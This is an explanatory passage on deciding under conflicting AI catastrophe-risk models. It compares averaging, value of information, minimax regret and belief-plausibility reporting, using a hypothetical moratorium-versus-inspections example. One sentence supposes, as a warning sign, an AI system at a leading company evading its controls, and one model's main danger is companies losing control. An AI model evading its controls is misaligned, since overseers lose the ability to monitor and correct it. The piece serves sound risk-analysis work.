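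When forecasters adjust their estimates towards each other's without saying so, their disagreement can look milder than it is. Suppose the people behind Models A and B, out of respect for each other, move their forecasts halfway towards the average of 16%. Without a moratorium, their published estimates become 23% and 9% instead of 30% and 2%. With one, they become 13% and 19% instead of 10% and 22%. The moratorium now appears to lower the risk by 10 points in A's forecast and raise it by 10 points in B's, half of what their models imply, although neither of them has learned anything about AI. The average is still 16% in both cases, so readers can't detect the adjustment from it.

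No one has time to examine every account in full. In the discussion under *Making decisions using multiple worldviews*, a post about acting on incompatible views, a commenter objects to treating each worldview as a "single monolithic black box". Someone replied that examining the reasoning inside each worldview works better where people can do it, but asked where they should spend their limited effort. For a moratorium, the obvious place is the part of each forecast that determines whether slowing the leading companies would help or harm.

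## Reporting and deciding without a single average

The best defence of averaging is that the average is often enough to make a single decision. Suppose a government gives Models A and B equal weight and must make a permanent choice today about whether to impose the moratorium. The average risk is 16% with or without it. If the two options cost the same, the government has no reason to prefer one, and learning that the models predict opposite 20-point effects shouldn't change its mind.

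In *Making confident decisions with model ensembles*, Roussos, Bradley and Frigg (2021) criticise averaging but explain why standard decision theory permits it. Under that theory, the best action is the one with the highest expected utility, which is calculated by multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. Models affect this sum only through the probabilities, and very different sets of models can average to the same probability.

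The government needs a separate arithmetic mean for each option, because it can't rank the options using one figure for the overall risk. If a catastrophe would be worse under one model than under the other, the government must average the expected harm rather than the risk alone.

### The value of finding out which model is right

Now suppose the government has another option, a system of inspections covering every developer, which would halve the risk under both models.

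| | Model A | Model B | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 30% | 2% | 16% |
| Moratorium | 10% | 22% | 16% |
| Inspections | 15% | 1% | 8% |

A government that must choose today needs only the last column, and it should choose inspections. But suppose researchers can find out which model is right before it decides. The government will then choose the moratorium if A is right, with a risk of 10%, and inspections if B is right, with a risk of 1%. The expected risk is therefore 5.5%, which is 2.5 percentage points lower than without the test. Decision theorists call this reduction the expected value of perfect information. No evidence about A and B could lower the expected risk of this decision by more.

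Nobody can calculate the test's value from the averages. If both models had given 16%, 16% and 8%, the last column would be the same, but the test would be worth nothing.

The test's value also depends on which actions are available. If inspections weren't an option, the same test would cut the expected risk by 10 points, from 16% to 6%. Inspections provide much of that benefit even if no one learns which model is right. They remain the best choice until the weight on Model A passes about 81%, so evidence that raised it from 50% to 75% would change the forecast but not the decision. The warning sign discussed earlier, a leading company's AI system evading its controls, would raise the weight to 89% and make the moratorium the better choice. Looking for that sign before deciding would reduce the expected risk from 8% to about 7%.

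Epidemiologists already make calculations like these. *Concurrent assessment of epidemiological and operational uncertainties for optimal outbreak control* keeps 37 models of Ebola separate and estimates how much health officials would gain by learning which one is right. That knowledge could help them reduce cases by 10.1% with a low budget, 33.6% with an intermediate one and 52.6% with a high one. It helps less when officials can't afford to act on it. *Value of information analysis for pandemic response*, which concerns intensive care beds for COVID-19 patients, found that further information about some scenarios had no value, so managers could act without studying them first.

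Information can also arrive too late to help much. *Adaptive Management and the Value of Information* compares culling strategies for a livestock epidemic. In one case, knowing from the start which model of the disease's spread was right would save an expected £45.9 million, but learning it a month into the outbreak and then changing tactics would save only £0.78 million. In another case, with all the models weighted equally, the best strategy that allowed for a later change began with a different tactic from the best fixed strategy. A government that expects to learn more may therefore need to consider the separate models even for its first decision.

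### A harvest planned for the wrong year

A parable from debates about AI timelines illustrates the danger of acting on an average date. A monarch must decide when to plant crops and has two equally trusted advisers. One expects heavy rain in three weeks, the other in ten years. The monarch averages their forecasts and decides to plant in a little over five years, which leads to famine whichever adviser is right. If the rain is three weeks away, the kingdom should plant now. If it is ten years away, a drought is coming and the kingdom should buy food now.

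Averaging the advisers' full probability distributions doesn't produce a useful date either. Suppose each adviser assumes that the chance of rain is the same every day, but one's median wait for rain is three weeks and the other's is ten years. The equal-weight mixture then has a median of 116 days. Planting on that day would be too late if the first adviser is right and far too early if the second is.

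Readers of the parable objected that the monarch had used the wrong average. The monarch should have estimated the kingdom's chance of eating under each plan, rather than averaging the dates and then picking an action to suit the result. Planting now works if the first adviser is right, buying food works if the second is right, and waiting never works. If the monarch trusts the advisers equally, the chances of success are 50%, 50% and zero. One reader suggested using betting markets to forecast crop success under each plan. If the treasury can pay for some planting and some food, splitting the money may be better still.

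Another reader complained that the parable seems to recommend preparing for any possible disaster. It gives that impression only because the drought in it has a 50% chance of happening.

An average can also be useful even if nobody expects the outcome to match it. If a company's shares will be worth either $100 or nothing, with equal probability, $50 is a fair price. But an investor needs to know the two possible values, not just their average, to see that it might also be worth buying options that pay out if the price moves far in either direction.

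The objections correctly identify the monarch's mistake, which was to average an input, such as a date, and then plan around that average. The parable is a good argument against doing this, but not against averaging the consequences of each action, as the table above does.

### Sets of probabilities and regret

The government may not accept that the weight on Model A is exactly 50%. Imprecise probability lets it use a set of probabilities instead. If it thinks the weight is between 30% and 70%, the risk is between 10.4% and 21.6% with no action, between 13.6% and 18.4% with a moratorium, and between 5.2% and 10.8% with inspections. Inspections are best at every weight in that range, so the government can choose them without settling on a single weight.

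Without inspections, taking no action is better if the weight on A is 30%, and the moratorium is better if it is 70%. The set alone doesn't produce a decision, so the government needs another rule, such as choosing the option with the lowest worst-case risk. Here that option is the moratorium, with a worst-case risk of 18.4%.

Minimax regret uses no weights at all. The regret of an action under a model is how much worse it does than the best available action under that model. The rule selects the action whose largest regret is smallest:

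| | Regret if A is right | Regret if B is right | Maximum regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No action | 20 points | 1 point | 20 points |
| Moratorium | 0 points | 21 points | 21 points |
| Inspections | 5 points | 0 points | 5 points |

Inspections again rank first. They may also be easier for both sides to accept, since people who believe Model A consider inspections only 5 points worse than the moratorium, and people who believe Model B consider them the best option.

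The economist Charles Manski has long worked on decisions that the evidence can't settle. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories Are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) relates these decisions to a problem in the philosophy of science, where the same evidence can fit more than one theory. *Minimax-Regret Climate Policy with Deep Uncertainty in Climate Modeling and Intergenerational Discounting* (DeCanio, Manski and Sanstad, 2022) applies minimax regret to climate policy instead of averaging the climate models or the discount rates.

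One study combined six climate models with seven discount rates, from 1% to 7%, to give 42 states of the world. For each state, it calculated the policy that minimised the total cost of cutting emissions and of climate damage. It then calculated how much each policy would lose in the other 41 states, and did the same for a policy of not cutting emissions.

Under their middle cost assumptions, doing nothing had a maximum regret of about 44% of the discounted value of future world output. The policy the rule selected, designed for a 2% discount rate, had a maximum regret of 0.27%. Policies designed for the same climate model and rates of 1%, 3% and 7% had maximum regrets of 0.5%, 0.9% and 5.1%. The rule selected a policy based on 2% under all nine sets of cost assumptions they tried.

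Minimax regret does not use evidence about which model is more likely. If the government became 95% sure of Model A, the average risk would be 14.3% with inspections and 10.6% with a moratorium, but the rule would still select inspections.

Dominitz and Manski (2026) offer a remedy in *Decision Theory with Degree of Membership in the State Space*. They give each possible state a "degree of membership" between 0 and 1, based on how seriously to take it, and multiply the regrets in that state by this number. Unlike probabilities, the degrees don't have to add up to 1. If Model A has a degree of 1 and Model B has 0.2, the moratorium's maximum regret falls from 21 points to 4.2, and it narrowly beats inspections. This lets the rule respond to evidence, but the government again has to choose numbers that can determine the answer.

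### Matching confidence to the stakes

Roussos and colleagues develop a method that uses wider ranges of probabilities when the stakes are higher. A decision maker starts with a precise estimate and surrounds it with progressively wider ranges, each of which deserves at least as much confidence as the one inside it. The stakes and the decision maker's cautiousness determine how much confidence the decision requires, and the decision maker uses the narrowest range that provides it.

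Roussos and colleagues give the example of an insurer selling one policy that pays $100,000 if a hurricane strikes Fort Lauderdale. Ten models put the probability between 0.61% and 0.92%, with a weighted average of 0.72%. Holding enough capital to pay the claim costs $5,000 a year, so the average implies a minimum price of $5,720. Underwriters told the researchers that they distrust such averages and add a safety margin. Doubling the probability, for example, would raise the price to $6,440.

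In the confidence approach, the insurer judges the stakes to be moderately high and uses a medium-confidence range of 0.68% to 0.76%. Pricing for the top of that range gives $5,760. If the insurer sold 20 such policies and spread the cost of capital across them, the price would be $970 with the average, $1,690 with the doubled probability and $1,010 with the confidence approach. The confidence approach therefore gives some protection against a wrong average and costs much less than doubling the probability.

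The method depends on ranges that deserve high confidence. Roussos and colleagues discuss a worst case in which nobody can identify a best model or trust a scoring rule, and the models may not cover every serious possibility. Even the widest range of model results then deserves only low confidence, so a high-stakes decision requires a wider one, possibly from 0 to 1. Forecasts of AI catastrophe are close to this case. If every probability from 0 to 1 is possible for every option, the method can't rank the options, but it does show that the models don't support a confident choice.

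### Belief and Plausibility

A single probability also doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) recommends reporting belief and plausibility as well. Belief is the strength of the evidence that something will happen. Plausibility is one minus the strength of the evidence that it won't.

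Suppose you have seen only three sides of a six-sided die. One has a star and two are blank. At least one of the six sides has a star, so the Belief that a roll will show a star is 1/6. At most four sides could have one, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who extrapolated from the three visible sides would give a probability of 1/3.

Lohn records such judgments as triplets of numbers that add up to 1: certainty that the event will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. For the die, the triplet is [1/6, 2/6, 3/6]. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. An expert who puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 25% could therefore mean [0.25, 0.75, 0], with no ignorance, or [0.001, 0.003, 0.996], with hardly any evidence either way. The Plausibility of catastrophe is 25% in the first case and 99.7% in the second.

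Two groups could even have the same Belief in catastrophe while giving very different probabilities. Lohn illustrates this with probabilities of 0.1% and 25%, based on the sceptics and the concerned group in the adversarial collaboration. The triplet [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] produces the first probability and [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] produces the second. If these triplets described the groups' views, the groups would agree about the evidence for catastrophe and disagree about the evidence against it, but nobody asked them the questions needed to find out.

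Combining several people's triplets is harder. Dempster's rule multiplies the experts' numbers, discards the combinations that contradict each other, and scales up the rest. Yager's rule counts the contradictions as ignorance instead. If we treat Models A and B as two experts with no ignorance, Dempster's rule gives a risk of 0.9% without a moratorium, the same figure we got earlier by squaring the geometric mean of their odds. Both calculations mistakenly treat rival answers as independent evidence. Yager's rule gives a Belief of 0.6% and a Plausibility of 31% without a moratorium, and 2.2% and 30% with one. This keeps the conflict visible, but a reader still can't tell from these numbers that the moratorium helps under one model and harms under the other.

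*Zadeh Example*, a page of software documentation, works through a well-known objection to Dempster's rule by the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh. One doctor gives a patient a 99% chance of meningitis and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Another gives a 99% chance of concussion and a 1% chance of a brain tumour. Each rules out the other's main diagnosis, so the tumour is the only possibility left, and Dempster's rule makes it certain.

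A defender of Dempster's rule could blame the doctors for ruling anything out completely. If we give each doctor a 1% chance of being unreliable and count that 1% as ignorance, the rule gives meningitis and concussion about 49% each and the tumour only 1.5%. This is much more sensible, but it shows that a tiny change in the inputs can reverse the conclusion when experts strongly disagree. Lohn acknowledges that the rules for combining evidence can produce paradoxical results and that none is always best. Sandia National Laboratories' *Combination of Evidence in Dempster-Shafer Theory* (2002) surveys alternatives.

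Lohn's two extra questions, which ask how strong the evidence is for and against a catastrophe, are useful even without these rules. The answers will still be guesses, and Lohn admits that asking for Belief and Plausibility is another attempt to "quantify the unknowable".

### What these methods cost

Someone who gives up the average may be unable to reach a decision, as happened with the range of weights once inspections were unavailable. But if Model A is right, a government that keeps waiting for agreement has in effect chosen the 30% risk.

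Every method here also depends on which models are on the list. In the climate study, the published regrets for the middle cost assumptions show that, without the 1% discount rate, the rule would have selected a policy designed for a 3% rate instead of 2%. DeCanio and colleagues used 1% as the lowest rate because their equations have no solution at zero.

Averages also depend on the list of models, but an unlikely model usually affects them less. Suppose an opponent of inspections proposes a Model C, in which inspections leak dangerous methods to careless developers. The risk in Model C is 60% with inspections and 5% with either alternative. If Model C gets 2% of the weight, taken equally from A and B, the average risk with inspections rises from 8% to 9%, and inspections remain the best option. But their maximum regret rises from 5 percentage points to 55, so minimax regret switches from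 inspections to no action.

The list of models may also omit the true one. Dominitz and Manski warn that listing too few models can make a useful action look pointless, and listing too many can make a bad action look worth considering. They describe a study that treated the US Federal Reserve as averaging three theories of the economy from 1960 onwards. Economists had not yet developed two of those theories in 1960, so the study gave each a starting probability of 1%. Dominitz and Manski would instead include those two in a remainder of unspecified theories, and ask decision makers to set limits on how well or badly each action could turn out if the truth lies in that remainder.

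Suppose the government uses ordinary probabilities, reserving 10% for "neither A nor B" and splitting the rest equally between A and B. The part of the risk that comes from A and B is then 14.4% with no action or a moratorium and 7.2% with inspections. Inspections remain the best choice unless, in the "neither" case, they would be more than 72 percentage points riskier than an alternative.

People who already know which policy they want can exploit these choices. Someone who favours drastic action can quote a high Plausibility, and an opponent can quote a low Belief. Lohn expects that widespread ignorance about AI may produce "alarmingly large plausibility numbers" that motivate more aggressive policy. Averaging can be exploited too, because, as Roussos and colleagues point out, there are so many scoring rules that some rule would support almost any reasonable answer. A government can limit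 this problem by choosing its decision rule and level of caution before it sees the results, and then using them for other decisions too.

### What to publish with an AI risk estimate

A reader who can see the parts of an estimate can try a different rule or different weights. The forecaster should therefore publish:

- a definition of the catastrophe, the period covered, and the policies assumed
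- each distinct causal account, with enough detail to show why an action would help or harm
- the risk under each account for every action under consideration, including doing nothing
- the weight on each account, who chose it and why, with something left over for accounts nobody has thought of
- the probability of important warning signs under each account
- the strength of the evidence for and against each account, and how much is unknown
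- any correction for doubts about the models, separate from their results
- the average, if there is one, and how the forecaster calculated it.

The risk under each action has to be a forecast of what would happen if somebody took that action. The panel forecasts for slow and rapid AI progress don't provide this, because they don't specify why progress was slow. Climate storylines provide the causal detail but don't include weights.

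In *Dark Speculation*, Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) suggest dividing the work between two groups. One group would write detailed scenarios, including what causes the harm and what might reduce it. Insurance underwriters, working independently, would then estimate the probabilities and losses. The US government already gives insurers terrorism scenarios and asks them to estimate their losses. One scenario specifies the street corner in Atlanta where a radioactive car bomb explodes, the amount of caesium-137 in the car, and the direction of the wind. Carpenter and colleagues want teams to repeat the process for AI because nobody can list all of its possible harms in advance.

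For the moratorium, a forecaster could fit the essential numbers into a small table:

| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Main danger | Leading companies lose control | Less careful developers take the lead |
| Weight | 50% | 50% |
| Risk with no action | 30% | 2% |
| Risk with a moratorium | 10% | 22% |
| Risk with inspections | 15% | 1% |
| Chance of the warning sign | 80% | 10% |

A reader who disagrees with the weights can replace them. With 90% weight on Model A, the risk is 27.2% with no action, 11.2% with a moratorium and 13.6% with inspections, so the moratorium becomes the best choice. Anyone who distrusts all weights can calculate the regrets instead. If the warning sign appears next year, readers can update the estimate without asking the forecaster for a new one.
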